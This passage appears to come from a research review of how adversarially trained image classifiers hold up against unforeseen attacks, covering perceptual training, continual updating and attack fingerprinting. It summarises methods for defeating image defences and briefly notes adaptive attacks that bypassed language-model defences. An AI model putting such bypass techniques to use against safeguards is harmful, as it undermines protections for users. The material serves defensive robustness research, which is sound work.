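The penalty raised accuracy against all the attacks together by 11.4 points for the L2 model and 10.1 points for the L-infinity model, but lowered accuracy on unaltered images by 3.3 and 9.9 points respectively. Repeating the training with three random seeds gave similar results. Most of the gain came from improved accuracy against StAdv, the attack both models had handled worst. The recolouring results, left out of the table, are hard to interpret. The paper reports that the regularised L2 model scored 67.30% against recolouring and the source attack together but 60.07% against recolouring alone, although adding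 an attack should never raise accuracy.

Gains were smaller on harder data. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, accuracy against all attacks rose from 2.42% to 3.48% with the L-infinity source. On ImageNette, a set of larger photographs in ten classes, it rose from 25.68% to 31.82%.

Low variation also helped when only the attack's settings changed. A model trained on ten-step recolouring scored 86.62% against ten steps but 39.11% against 100. Adding the penalty to the same training raised the score against 100 steps to 72.92%.

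Training on the test attacks still worked better for a ResNet-18. Dai and colleagues trained one on all four target attacks with Tramèr and Boneh's max strategy, and it reached 27.23% against their union, compared with 11.27% and 10.58% for the regularised models. With a larger network, regularisation did better, reaching 13.26% against 4.98% for the max strategy, though Dai and colleagues suspect that they trained the max model for too few epochs.

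### How loose the bound is

Dai and colleagues acknowledge that their bounds "can be quite loose" and may be poor predictors of the loss on an unforeseen attack. They checked this by putting measured variations and slopes into the formula. The table shows the results for the L-infinity source when the attacker's limit doubles to 16/255.

| Model | Source variation | Source loss | Predicted ceiling on target loss | Actual target loss |
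|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 4.90 | 0.93 | 12.85 | 2.44 |
| With penalty | 0.98 | 1.26 | 3.64 | 1.76 |

Both upper bounds are above 2.30, the loss of a network that ignores the image, so they can't rule out a useless model. The changes are still in the right direction, since the penalty cut variation to a fifth and reduced the gap between source and target loss from 1.51 to 0.50.

In another test, with an L2 source and a doubled L2 limit, the regularised model's actual loss was 1.51, above its predicted ceiling of 1.16. A valid upper bound can't be lower than the actual loss, so the estimate of the variation or of the slope must have been wrong. These figures support using variation as a rough guide to which of two models will transfer better, but they give no usable guarantee for either.

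### One broad set in place of a list

Perceptual adversarial training (PAT) keeps ordinary adversarial training but changes the source. Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi (2020), in *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness*, wanted to train against every alteration that a person wouldn't notice. Nobody can compute that set exactly, so they approximated it with LPIPS, a distance between images that works as follows:

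1. Run both images through a neural network and record the activations in each layer.
2. Scale the activations at each position to length one, and adjust for the size of the layer.
3. Join the results into one long list φ(*x*) for each image, and take the straight-line distance between the two lists.

An alteration is allowed if this distance is at most ε. The network that measures it can be a fixed one, such as the older classifier AlexNet, or the classifier being trained, in which case the allowed set changes during training. Variation regularisation starts with a fixed set of allowed images and penalises movement in their features. PAT instead limits how far certain features may move and trains the network to classify every image within that limit correctly.

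To check LPIPS against human vision, Laidlaw and colleagues showed people an original photograph and an altered one for a second each and asked whether the two were the same. They collected about 14,000 answers covering seven attacks at three sizes. An attack's average LPIPS distance, computed with AlexNet, correlated at 0.94 with the share of people who noticed a difference.

The next table gives accuracies for ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10, with perturbation limits of 8/255 for L-infinity and 1 for L2. The last three rows come from Dai and colleagues, who added variation regularisation to PAT.

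| Training | No attack | L-infinity | L2 | StAdv | Recolouring | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L-infinity PGD | 86.8 | 49.0 | 19.2 | 4.8 | 54.5 | 1.0 |
| L2 PGD | 85.0 | 39.5 | 47.8 | 7.8 | 53.5 | 4.0 |
| Max strategy on all four | 84.0 | 25.7 | 30.5 | 40.0 | 63.8 | 21.4 |
| PAT, own features | 82.4 | 30.2 | 34.9 | 46.4 | 71.0 | 21.9 |
| PAT, AlexNet, ε = 1 | 71.6 | 28.7 | 33.3 | 64.5 | 67.5 | 27.8 |
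| The same with λ = 0.1 | 72.5 | 29.4 | 35.1 | 61.8 | 70.7 | 28.8 |
| PAT, AlexNet, ε = 0.5 | 86.6 | 38.8 | 44.3 | 5.8 | 60.8 | 2.1 |
| The same with λ = 0.1 | 85.1 | 31.4 | 37.1 | 44.9 | 80.5 | 24.9 |

PAT beat the max strategy without training on any of the four attacks, and it took a quarter of the time. On ImageNet-100, a set of larger photographs in 100 classes, PAT scored 32.5% against five attacks together, compared with 12.3% for L2 training. These were the best results of their time. Ibrahim and colleagues later included a perceptually trained model in their tests.

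Dai and colleagues object that the perceptual attack was the strongest of those tested, and that its set already contains a large part of the others. Laidlaw and colleagues' own data support this. On ImageNet-100, their perceptual attack could fool the network on nearly every image that an L2 or StAdv attack could. PAT's success is then mainly evidence for choosing a better set *S*, as proponents of the worst-case view recommend, and little evidence of robustness to attacks outside that set, such as visible stickers.

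PAT also did not make the network robust to all the perturbations in the set it trains against. The strongest perceptual attack, limited to half the training distance, cut the accuracy of the AlexNet version on CIFAR-10 to 9.8%. Variation regularisation raised this to 30.8%.

The last two rows of the table are better evidence for transfer. With ε = 0.5, training covers a smaller set of alterations, and plain PAT gives almost no protection against StAdv. Adding the penalty raised accuracy against all four attacks together from 2.1% to 24.9%. This is close to the result for ε = 1, and accuracy on unaltered images is 13.5 points higher than it was there. Accuracy against L-infinity and L2 attacks fell by about seven points each, so the gain came entirely from StAdv and recolouring. The search for StAdv examples relies on gradients, so gradient masking could account for part of the gain.

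The result also depended on the penalty's weight. With λ = 0.05 instead of 0.1, accuracy against all four attacks was only 3.7%. A defender without StAdv to test on would have no obvious way to know that the larger weight was needed.

### Unforeseen attacks since 2022

All these defences have fared worse in wider tests. *MultiRobustBench* (2023) tested 16 defended models on nine kinds of attack at 20 strengths each. Against the worst of the 180 attacks, every model did worse than random guessing.

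In *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training*, Dai, Cianfarani and colleagues (2025) compared variation regularisation with simpler penalties. They trained each model on one attack and tested it on twelve, including artificial snow, wood-grain patterns and kaleidoscope patterns. The table gives accuracy against all twelve together.

| Penalty | L2 source | L-infinity source |
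|---|---|---|
| None | 0.10 | 1.31 |
| Variation | 5.40 | 5.08 |
| Distance from the unaltered image's logits | 5.94 | 5.52 |
| Change in the logits under uniform random noise | 6.23 | 8.36 |

Random noise did best, although it doesn't search for the worst alteration in the source. This fits the general idea that steady outputs transfer, but it weakens the case for controlling variation over the source in particular. Noise also reduced accuracy on unaltered images more than the variation penalty did. With the L-infinity source, that accuracy fell from 85.53% to 78.04% with noise and to 82.58% with the penalty.

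The same paper reports a much stronger result on a shorter list of attacks. Penalising the distance between the logits of the attacked and unaltered images, with λ = 1 and only L2 attacks in training, raised accuracy against L2, L-infinity, StAdv and recolouring together from 1.24% to 31.27%. Accuracy on unaltered images fell by less than two points. Training on all four attacks reached 37.44% with the max strategy and 30.39% with the avg strategy, so the model trained on one attack did about as well as one trained on four. The penalty's weight mattered here too: accuracy against StAdv was 48.23% with λ = 1 and 17.44% with λ = 0.5. The penalty is based on a related bound that doesn't require the target to contain the source, and its main purpose is to help models adapt to new attacks after deployment.

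In 2026, Hou and Liu made two-dimensional maps of the features in a network's last hidden layer. When the attack's size differed from the one used in training, the classes in an ordinary adversarially trained network split into fragments. Their own network takes the attack's size limit as an input. Its classes stayed together even when that input was wrong, and its accuracy on CIFAR-10 was higher than the ordinary network's in every such comparison. These maps can distort distances, so the accuracies are better evidence.

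Purification uses a second model to remove the attacker's changes before classification, so it tries to stabilise the input rather than the features. *AMRM-Pure* (2026) reports that a CIFAR-10 classifier using ADBM, a purifier tuned only on L-infinity attacks, had 63.30% accuracy against L2 attacks with a limit of 1 and 49.60% against L1 attacks with a limit of 12. PAT scored 33.3% at the same L2 limit, though with a different network and test procedure.

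*Model-Free Adversarial Purification via Coarse-To-Fine Tensor Network Representation* (2025) also found that purification transfers better than adversarial training to new norms. It concluded that adversarial training, including PAT, works only against the attacks used in training. That is too strong, because PAT gives some robustness to StAdv and recolouring without training on them. However, when the attack procedure changed but the L-infinity limit did not, the paper found that adversarially trained models were more robust than earlier purifiers.

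## The view that defences must be updated as attacks change

Under both the worst-case view and the stable-features view, the defender finishes training before the attacker acts. Some researchers doubt that any model trained this way can stay robust, because an attacker can study the finished defence and look for whatever it missed, so no set of training attacks can represent future ones. If they are right, a defender mainly needs a fast way to repair the model after each new attack.

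### Domains chosen by an opponent

Unlike a new hospital, a new attack is chosen because the model fails on it, and this undermines several steps of domain generalisation reasoning.

Testing on held-out domains works if the domains are roughly a random sample. If hospitals are, accuracy at a few held-out hospitals is a fair estimate of accuracy at the next one. But attackers don't have to choose attacks at random. Suppose there are 1,000 possible attacks and a model withstands 990 of them. A defender who tests ten at random will see the model withstand them all about 90% of the time, and the model would withstand a new random attack 99% of the time. An attacker who can try all 1,000 will still find one that works.

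The estimate also goes out of date once the defender deploys the model, because attackers respond to the defence they face.

Extrapolation has a similar problem, because REx assumes that shifts at test time resemble the shifts in training but are larger. This assumption may be wrong by chance when the domains are hospitals, but an attacker has a reason to violate it. Training has already reduced the weaknesses that the seen attacks exploit, so the remaining weaknesses that are easiest to exploit are likely to be of a different kind.

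Keeping the largest risk low over every possible domain is still the right goal, since it already allows for an opponent. But a few seen attacks aren't enough to infer the largest risk over all possible attacks. This problem is less severe if attackers have little choice. Someone who can only reuse published attacks, without access to the model, is a bit more like a new hospital, whose data may differ from the training data but aren't chosen to make the model fail.

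### Image defences that failed against fitted attacks

In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), Athalye, Carlini and Wagner examined nine defences from that year's ICLR, a machine-learning conference. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients, a form of gradient masking caused by the defence's design. Standard attacks failed against these seven because the gradients were missing, random or numerically useless, although adversarial examples still existed.

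Thermometer encoding, for example, replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros, so that with ten levels 0.66 becomes six ones followed by four zeros. Because the encoding changes in jumps, it gives an attacker no useful gradient. Its designers wrote a special attack for encoded images, trained a network on it, and reported 80% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with an L-infinity limit of about 8/255. Athalye and colleagues cut accuracy to 30% by computing the network's answers with the real encoding but replacing it with a smooth ramp when computing gradients. The network had learned to resist the attack used in training, but a better search within the same limit defeated it.

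Two other defences failed in similar ways:

- One resized and padded each image at random before classifying it. Averaging the gradient over many random draws lowered its accuracy from 32.8% to 0%.
- PixelDefend, an early purifier, claimed 46% accuracy. Its designers had dismissed attacks through the whole system as impractical, but an approximate gradient was enough to reduce accuracy to 9%. This is a reason for caution about the high scores of newer purifiers.

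Athalye and colleagues overcame six of the seven defences completely and one partially. They stayed within the threat model that each defence's designers had chosen, so the defences failed against new search procedures, not new kinds of alteration. Mądry and colleagues' adversarial training kept 47% accuracy in the same tests, and it has lost only a few percentage points under the later AutoAttack. A fixed defence can therefore withstand years of new attacks if the set of allowed alterations stays the same. The case for updating defences is stronger when attackers change that set.

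Athalye and colleagues define an adaptive attack as one constructed after the defence is fully specified, using knowledge of that defence and limited only by the threat model. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) used adaptive attacks to bypass 12 language-model defences, most of which had shown near-zero attack success in their original evaluations.

### Resilience and continual adaptive robustness

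Dai, Xiang and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, argue that the usual definition of robustness is too demanding because it requires one fixed model to withstand every future attack. The best defence in MultiRobustBench had only 3.3% accuracy against its worst attack. They also argue that the definition is incomplete because it treats security as a game that ends when the attacker wins and doesn't cover what the defender should do next.

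They propose a goal called adversarial resilience. Suppose an attacker discovers a new kind of alteration at some moment. A resilient defence must then meet four conditions:

- The model in use has an error of at most δ<sub>k</sub> on the attacks already known.
- Its error is at most δ<sub>u</sub> once the new attack is included. This limit can be looser than δ<sub>k</sub>.
- Within a short time Δt, the defence produces a new model with an error of at most δ<sub>k</sub> on all the attacks, including the new one.
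- Error on unaltered images stays below a limit of its own throughout.

Updating a defence as attacks change is hard because the defender may have few examples of the new attack, and may see only the incoming images, without their correct labels or the original versions. An attacker who knows that the defence learns from incoming images can also damage it by sending misleading ones, which is called poisoning.

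Dai and colleagues therefore suggest starting with an easier problem, continual adaptive robustness, in which the defender eventually learns how the new attack works, perhaps from a published paper or the company's security team, and can run it on labelled training images. This removes the poisoning problem and the shortage of examples. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) restore part of the difficulty in *Robustness Under Data Scarcity*, which studies updates from only a few adversarial examples per stage.

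The 2024 paper still calls for more research on unseen attacks. When a new attack appears, the model in use has not been trained on it, so meeting the limit δ<sub>u</sub> depends on robustness to unseen attacks. A model that already partly resists the new attack should also need less repair.

Older theoretical work supports reacting to attacks. In *A Learning-Based Approach to Reactive Security*, Barth, Rubinstein and colleagues (2009) used a game-theoretic model in which the attacker knows the defender's strategy completely. They proved that a defender who reacts to attacks can compete with the best fixed defence, as long as the defender learns from past attacks and doesn't overreact to the latest one. The model is general and doesn't involve neural networks, but overreaction is a problem for them too.

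### Forgetting old attacks

Dai and colleagues (2025) studied continual robust training, which means adversarial training on the known attacks, then a short period of further training (fine-tuning) whenever a new attack appears. In their main experiment, they trained a large network on L2 attacks on CIFAR-10 for 100 epochs, then fine-tuned it for ten epochs for each new attack, in the order StAdv, L-infinity and recolouring.

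The simplest way to update a defence is to fine-tune it on only the newest attack. Fine-tuning on StAdv raised accuracy against it from 2.08% to 54.50%, but accuracy against L2 attacks fell from 69.70% to 45.45%. The next update, on L-infinity attacks, reduced accuracy against StAdv to 11.17%. This loss of earlier robustness is catastrophic forgetting, a familiar problem when networks learn tasks one after another.

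A defender can reduce forgetting by replaying old attacks during each update. The replay method in these experiments, adapted from earlier work by Croce and Hein, uses one known attack per batch, choosing attacks with a high recent loss more often. *Dynamic Dual-level Defense Routing for Continual Adversarial Training* (2025) instead combines specialised parts of a network, called experts.

### A bound on the gap between two attacks

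Dai and colleagues also wanted to make the network itself less prone to forgetting. Let *h*(*x*) be the logits for an image, and let $C_1(x)$ and $C_2(x)$ be the versions of it that two attacks allow. Suppose the first attack causes the higher average loss. With high probability over a sample of *n* images,

$$L_1(h) - L_2(h) \le \frac{M_1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(\max_{x' \in C_1(x_i)} \lVert h(x') - h(x_i)\rVert_2 + \max_{x' \in C_2(x_i)} \lVert h(x') - h(x_i)\rVert_2\right) + D$$

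The constant $M_1$ limits how fast the loss changes with the logits. *D* allows for sampling error and shrinks as *n* grows. For a loss between 0 and 1, 10,000 images and 95% confidence, *D* is about 0.014.

The proof has three steps:

1. As in the proof for variation, the two attacks' losses on an image differ by at most a constant, here $M_1$, times the distance between the logits of the two attacked images.
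2. That distance can't exceed the length of a detour through the unaltered image's logits, which is the sum of the two distances in the formula.
3. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages of bounded quantities, limits how far the sample average can be from the true one.

A similar argument bounds how much the loss rises from unaltered images to the worse of the two attacks on each image.

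The bound suggests penalising the distance that a known attack can move the logits:

$$R(h) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\max_{x' \in C(x_i)} \lVert h(x') - h(x_i)\rVert_2$$

Here *m* is the number of training images. Dai and colleagues call this adversarial L2 regularisation and add λ*R*(*h*) to the training loss, both at the start and in later updates. The penalty is always between 50% and 100% of the variation used in variation regularisation. To save time, they search for the largest distance with a single gradient step.

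The bound gives a good reason to use the penalty against known attacks, because training can reduce both distances. Against an unknown attack, the defender can reduce only one. The other depends on the attack itself, and the theorem doesn't guarantee that this distance is small. Experiments are therefore needed to show whether logits that are more stable under one attack are also more stable under the next.

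### Results of updating

The table shows the CIFAR-10 network after all three updates. The last two columns give ensemble accuracy over the four attacks and how long the final update took.

| Update method | No attack | L2 | StAdv | L-infinity | Recolouring | All four | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newest attack only | 90.41 | 66.47 | 3.93 | 29.60 | 69.03 | 2.49 | 3.11 |
| The same with the penalty | 90.45 | 61.58 | 25.77 | 27.43 | 69.26 | 19.20 | 4.24 |
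| Replay | 86.64 | 68.76 | 44.81 | 36.02 | 68.05 | 29.44 | 2.34 |
| Replay with the penalty | 87.62 | 68.14 | 58.50 | 36.39 | 72.35 | 34.92 | 3.35 |
| Max strategy on all known attacks | 83.64 | 66.21 | 57.53 | 37.77 | 69.32 | 36.02 | 8.45 |

The penalty added 5.48 points to replay. Fine-tuning with the max strategy and no penalty did slightly better, but its three updates took 18.1 hours in total, compared with 9.7 hours for replay with the penalty. It also takes longer with each attack added to the list. Training a new network on all four attacks with the max strategy took 61 hours and gained only another 1.4 points.

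The network had most of its final robustness before any update. The penalised L2 network already had 31.27% accuracy against all four attacks, and three rounds of replay with the penalty added less than four points. The first round left the network weaker against all four attacks together than it had been before. It raised accuracy against StAdv from 48.23% to 65.14%, but accuracy against L-infinity attacks, which the defender didn't yet know about, fell from 34.00% to 15.36%. The next update reversed this loss.

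Results also varied between datasets. The next table gives accuracy against all four attacks after the last update. When training began with L-infinity attacks, the later ones were StAdv, recolouring and L2, in that order.

| Dataset and first attack | Replay | Replay with the penalty | New network, max strategy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, L2 | 29.44 | 34.92 | 37.44 |
| CIFAR-10, L-infinity | 37.23 | 38.24 | 37.44 |
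| ImageNette, L2 | 36.31 | 42.62 | 55.31 |
| ImageNette, L-infinity | 50.55 | 51.95 | 55.31 |
| CIFAR-100, L2 | 10.57 | 8.11 | 18.74 |
| CIFAR-100, L-infinity | 15.83 | 15.96 | 19.15 |

The order of the attacks mattered more than the penalty. On all three datasets, starting with L-infinity attacks without the penalty beat starting with L2 attacks with it. A defender can't control which attacks come later but can choose which to train on first. Dai and colleagues leave open how to make that choice. On ImageNette and CIFAR-100, training a new network was clearly better than updating an old one.

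To check that the results didn't depend on a few attacks, Dai and colleagues also tested 144 pairs of first and second attacks on ImageNette, drawn from twelve attack types. When both attacks were of the same type, the second had a larger limit. Using the penalty only during fine-tuning improved accuracy against both attacks together in most cases. The gain was 8.66 points when a kaleidoscope pattern followed StAdv, and 7.85 points when artificial snow followed L2. Accuracy on unaltered images tended to fall.

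Random noise, which had helped in the initial training, lowered accuracy for many of the pairs when used during fine-tuning.

### Exposure after each new attack

A defender who relies on updates is exposed from the first use of a new attack until the repaired model is running. Faster fine-tuning shortens only the last part of this period. Before fine-tuning can begin, someone has to notice the attack and work out how to reproduce it, which may take much longer than three hours. In continual adaptive robustness, Δt begins only when the defender learns of the attack, and Dai and colleagues acknowledge that a real system would need good monitoring to detect new attacks.

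During this period, the defender depends on the old model's robustness to an attack it never trained on. In the CIFAR-10 experiment, StAdv succeeded against the ordinary L2 model on about 98% of images and against the penalised one on about 52%. Better generalisation can make the exposure much less damaging, though it can't remove it.

How much the exposure matters depends on the application. The 2024 position paper mentions social media filters and face authentication. A filter that misses some harmful posts for a day and then catches similar ones may still be useful. With face authentication, one impersonation may do all the damage, and a later update can't undo it.

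The experiments on updating also test only part of the objection that motivates it. Dai and colleagues computed each attack against the current network but fixed the order of the attack types in advance. A real opponent could inspect each updated network and choose the attack type it handles worst.

Updating and domain generalisation are compatible, since a defender could train with REx first and fine-tune later. The 2025 experiments did not include REx as a starting method, so they don't show whether equalising the losses on known attacks would reduce the training needed for later updates.

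## Do attacks produce distinct and stable distributions?

Training for equal risk across attacks can only help if the attacks produce distinct distributions and the differences last long enough for the network to learn from them. These are the first two assumptions of the domain argument, and experiments provide evidence on both.

### Naming the attack from the alteration

Ibrahim and colleagues tested whether a network could tell which attack had produced an adversarial example. They ran nine attacks on CIFAR-10's aeroplane pictures, all against one network that they had adversarially trained on L-infinity PGD. They subtracted the original picture from each adversarial example to isolate the alteration, then rescaled every alteration to the same average and spread so that its overall size couldn't reveal the attack. To identify the attacks, they took a vision transformer pretrained on ImageNet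 and trained only its last layer.

The classifier identified the right attack for 45.1% of new aeroplane images, compared with 11% for guessing. For seven of the nine attacks, its most common answer was correct. It could even distinguish PGD with a perturbation limit of 8/255 from PGD with a limit of 12/255 and more steps.

One of the two failures was the weaker of two Carlini–Wagner attacks. It stops early when its search gets stuck, which leaves some pictures almost unaltered, so there is little to identify. The stronger version avoids this and was easier to recognise. The other failure was DeepFool with a limit of 8/255, which the transformer mistook for PGD with the same limit. The attacked network was about equally accurate under both (46.3% and 47.3%). A separate two-way classifier told them apart about 63% of the time, where guessing gives 50%, so the two distributions differ but probably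 overlap. AutoAttack has the same limit and does similar damage but caused no such confusion.

These scores probably understate how distinct attacks can be. Nicholson and Emanuele (2023), in *Reverse engineering adversarial attacks with fingerprints from adversarial examples*, trained a whole ResNet-50 to identify 17 combinations of attack, norm and size, and it reached 99.4% accuracy. Their task was easier, though, because they attacked an undefended network. They also don't mention rescaling the alterations, and without rescaling, the ResNet-50 could probably detect the size limit from the largest pixel changes.

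A classifier receives whole images, though, and an alteration that is easy to identify by itself may be hard to find in a picture. *Identification of Attack-Specific Signatures in Adversarial Examples* (Souri, Khorramshahi et al., 2021) tested this on CIFAR-10 with five attacks and a class for clean images. The network was right 57.5% of the time when given only the images and 94.2% when also given the true alterations. Accuracy was again 94.2% when a second network estimated the alterations from the attacked images alone, so the images themselves contain enough information to separate the attacks.

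### Detectable differences and differences in risk

The bound that Bashivan and colleagues used measures distance with a version of the H-divergence. *Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks* (2015) defines this for two distributions *P* and *Q* and a chosen family H of yes-or-no classifiers:

$$d_{\mathcal H}(P,Q) = 2\,\sup_{h\in\mathcal H}\Big|\Pr_{P}[h=1]-\Pr_{Q}[h=1]\Big|$$

Suppose a discriminator from this family sees equally many examples from *P* and *Q*, answers 1 for *P* and 0 for *Q*, and is right with probability *a*. Its probability of answering 1 is then 2*a* − 1 higher on *P* than on *Q*, so the divergence is at least 2(2*a* − 1). This lower bound is 0 for a discriminator that guesses at random and 2 for a perfect one. The 63% accuracy for DeepFool against PGD gives a lower bound of 0.52.

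This is only a lower bound, since a better discriminator might exist. *Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests* (2016) uses the same reasoning as a statistical test: accuracy reliably above chance on held-out data is evidence that two distributions differ. Accuracy near chance may only mean that the discriminator is too weak. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) gives an example in which a linear classifier fails to separate two domains but a nonlinear one separates them fairly well. Ibrahim and colleagues trained only a linear layer on fixed features, so its failure to separate some attacks is weak evidence that their distributions coincide.

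A high score doesn't show that the attacked network performs differently on the two domains either. With a divergence of 0.52, the bound would allow a gap in risk of at least 26 percentage points between DeepFool and PGD, but the actual gap was one point. If an attack also set one corner pixel to a value the classifier ignores, a discriminator could identify the attack every time, but the classifier's risk wouldn't change.

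The theorem avoids some of this problem by using a narrower family of discriminators, HΔH. Each discriminator outputs 1 where two candidate classifiers disagree and 0 where they agree. A difference that doesn't affect any candidate classifier's output therefore adds nothing to the divergence. The vision transformer isn't restricted to this family, so its accuracy measures a different distance from the theorem's.

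A difference in risk, however, can always be used to tell two attacks apart. The ResNet-18 trained on L2 PGD classified 70.9% of images correctly under that attack and 9.7% under L-infinity PGD. A rule that guesses "L2" when the network classifies an image correctly and "L-infinity" when it doesn't would name the right attack 80.6% of the time, given equal numbers of images from each. This rule needs the true class labels, but it is more relevant to REx than the transformer's guesses because REx compares risks.

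Some evidence suggests that networks fail differently under different attacks. Souri and colleagues used saliency maps, which estimate how much each parameter contributes to an error, and found that different attacks affect different parts of the network even when the maps are averaged over thousands of images. Training on one attack may therefore leave the parts that another exploits unprotected, though saliency maps alone can't establish this.

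Two attacks can also have identical distributions and still be more dangerous together than alone. Running PGD twice from random starting points gives two sets of examples that no discriminator can separate, because the same procedure produced both. But the two runs may fool the network on different images, which is why Maini and colleagues' restarts lowered accuracy. Tramèr and Boneh's worst-case score includes these losses, while a comparison of distributions misses them.

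### Domains that move during training

Domain generalisation theory normally assumes fixed domains, but attacks depend on the model being trained, so the domains REx extrapolates from change at every training step. This also makes it harder to compare two models, because each is tested on different images, generated to fool that particular model.

Tian and Mao (2023), in *On robust overfitting*, measured how much one attack's distribution changes during adversarial training:

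1. They trained a network on PGD and saved it at a series of checkpoints.
2. At each checkpoint, they ran the same PGD attack against the saved network on every training and test image.
3. They trained a new network from scratch on the attacked training images, with no further attacks, and tested it on the attacked test images.

On CIFAR-10, the new networks' average error rose from 3.6% at checkpoint 80 to 23.89% at checkpoint 120. On CIFAR-100, it rose from 19% to 48.99%. The attack's settings stayed the same, but its images became much harder to learn from. The alterations became smaller and their directions more varied. On MNIST, the error stayed low.

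The rise coincided with robust overfitting, in which robust accuracy keeps improving on training images but not on new ones. Tian and Mao found a strong correlation between the two, and varying the strength of weight decay, which discourages large parameters, changed both together. These results don't establish which causes the other. For REx, the rise means that an attack can change from an easy domain to a hard one halfway through training, so its loss can increase relative to the others for reasons unrelated to any fixed difference between attacks.

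A precedent from reinforcement learning worried Ibrahim and colleagues. An agent's data change as its behaviour improves, and what a network learns from outdated data can make it generalise worse later.

Moving attacks cause a more specific problem for the training gradient. When θ changes, the risk under attack *A* changes in two ways:

$$\nabla_\theta R_A = \mathbb{E}\Big[\nabla_\theta L(\theta, x', y)\Big|_{x'=A(x,y,\theta)} + \big(\partial_\theta A\big)^{\top}\nabla_{x'} L(\theta, x', y)\Big]$$

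The first term treats the attacked image as fixed, and the second accounts for how that image changes with the parameters. Adversarial training normally uses only the first term. Danskin's theorem justifies this for an attack that finds the highest loss in a fixed set. DeepFool and Carlini–Wagner search for small alterations instead, so the theorem doesn't cover them and the second term may matter. An update meant to equalise the losses can then fail to do so when the attacks are rerun on the updated model.

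The variance penalty can also fall because an attack has become weaker, even though a better search might still succeed. If more Carlini–Wagner searches get stuck, that domain contains more images that are nearly clean, and its loss moves towards the clean loss, which reduces the variance.

Moving data don't have to prevent learning, however. Abdollahpoorrostam, Cuturi and colleagues (2026), in *Brenier Meets Adversarial Training*, study an attacker who may move each image any distance but pays a penalty for doing so. Let *F*(θ) be the loss, less that penalty, when the attacker responds as well as possible. They prove that after *H* training steps, with the attack recomputed at each one,

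$$F(\bar\theta) - F(\theta^\star) \le \frac{L_\theta\,\lVert\theta_0-\theta^\star\rVert_2}{\sqrt{H}} + \frac{1}{H}\sum_{t=0}^{H-1}\varepsilon_t$$

Here $\bar\theta$ is the average of the parameters over training, $\theta_0$ the starting point, $\theta^\star$ the best possible choice and $L_\theta$ an upper bound on the size of the gradient. The term $\varepsilon_t$ is how far the attack at step *t* falls short of the best response. Quadrupling the number of steps halves the first term, but more training doesn't remove the second.

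The proof requires a loss that is convex in the parameters. Neural networks don't have one, but the paper expects the conclusion to hold near local minima. By this argument, the movement does no harm if every attack is nearly optimal. REx doesn't meet that condition, because it deliberately trains on attacks of unequal strength and compares them. So the theorem is reassuring for ordinary adversarial training but hardly applies to REx.

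### The mark of the attacked model

Attack distributions also differ between separately trained networks. In *Adversarial Attack Attribution*, Dotter, Xie and colleagues (2021) attacked three undefended architectures and trained a classifier to identify which one each adversarial example targeted. On CIFAR-10, the classifier was right 50% of the time for Carlini–Wagner and 83% for L-infinity FGSM, compared with 33% for guessing. *Can Adversarial Examples Be Parsed to Reveal Victim Model Information?* (2023) used a similar approach on 135 networks and recovered details such as the type of activation function and the proportion of weights set to zero.

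There is good evidence that an attack can have a recognisable distribution across models. *PRAT* (Ambati, Akhtar and colleagues, 2023) trained a system to identify 13 attacks from examples made against a ResNet-50. The system was right 75.4% of the time on new examples made against that network, 73.6% on examples made against a DenseNet-121 and 69.8% on examples made against an InceptionV3. But all three networks were standard undefended classifiers, and four of the "attacks" were Gaussian noise, salt-and-pepper noise, blur and reduced contrast, which are easy to recognise on any network. The system mostly confused DeepFool, Carlini–Wagner and NewtonFool, which all search for small alterations. Ibrahim and colleagues use two of these three as separate domains.

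Adversarial training probably makes attacks more alike. *Robustifying ℓ∞ Adversarial Training to the Union of Perturbation Models* (2021) compared the directions of L1, L2 and L-infinity alterations. Against an adversarially trained network, all three fitted into a much smaller shared space spanned by 250 directions. The paper attributes this to a flatter boundary between classes, which makes the best routes across it similar for different attacks.

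*Defense That Attacks* (2025) reports that alterations made against adversarially trained networks also carry over better to other networks, including other architectures. Together these results suggest a trade-off between the two assumptions, stability and distinctness. As a network becomes more robust, attacks on it may become less specific to it. This would make the domains more stable but less distinct from one another, leaving REx less to compare. The 45.1% in the aeroplane experiment may be low partly because the attacked network was already robust.

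### What counts as one domain

The word "attack" can refer to a search method, a norm, a particular tuning or a method run against a particular model. Suppose a defender has trained only on L-infinity PGD with a limit of 8/255. Whether a test attack is unseen depends on the definition:

| What a domain is | Example of an unseen domain | Example of a seen domain |
|---|---|---|
| A search method | DeepFool with the same limit | PGD with a limit of 12/255 |
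| A norm | L2 PGD | DeepFool with the same limit |
| A tuning of a method | PGD with a limit of 12/255 | PGD with identical settings |
| A method run against one model | The same PGD after the next update | The same PGD before the update |

The last definition is too strict to be useful, because it makes every attack unseen at test time unless the defender attacked the finished model during training. Treating each norm as a domain is closer to the worst-case view, because it groups attacks by which perturbations are allowed.

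Attacks that use different norms can produce completely separate sets of adversarial examples. *Provable robustness against all adversarial l_p-perturbations for p≥1* (2019) attacked ordinary networks and found that none of its L1 examples lay within the L-infinity limit, and none of its L-infinity examples lay within the L1 limit. But on MNIST, the L2 examples did lie within the L-infinity limit, so changing the norm doesn't guarantee images outside the original limit.

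Classifiers are less consistent at telling apart different settings of the same attack. In Dotter and colleagues' CIFAR-10 tests, they could partly distinguish three settings of Carlini–Wagner, with accuracies of 50% to 68%, but did no better than guessing on three settings of L2 DeepFool. On MNIST, they identified the settings of L-infinity DeepFool at least 91% of the time. Changing an attack's settings may therefore produce a new domain or almost the same one, depending on the attack and dataset.

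*Transfer of Adversarial Robustness Between Perturbation Types* (2019) found that testing whether robustness to one type of perturbation carries over to another requires a wide range of perturbation sizes. A test at one size can't justify calling a model robust to an entire attack method or norm.

Ibrahim and colleagues count new tunings as unseen attacks, so some of their unseen attacks are less new than others. On CIFAR-10, they trained some models on DeepFool with a limit of about 3/255 and PGD with a limit of 8/255, then tested them on DeepFool at 8/255. This tuning was new, but PGD training had already covered the alterations it allows. In their tuned experiment, each of the five networks had an accuracy under this DeepFool within three points of its accuracy under PGD. Success against this DeepFool is therefore weak evidence of robustness to new kinds of attack.

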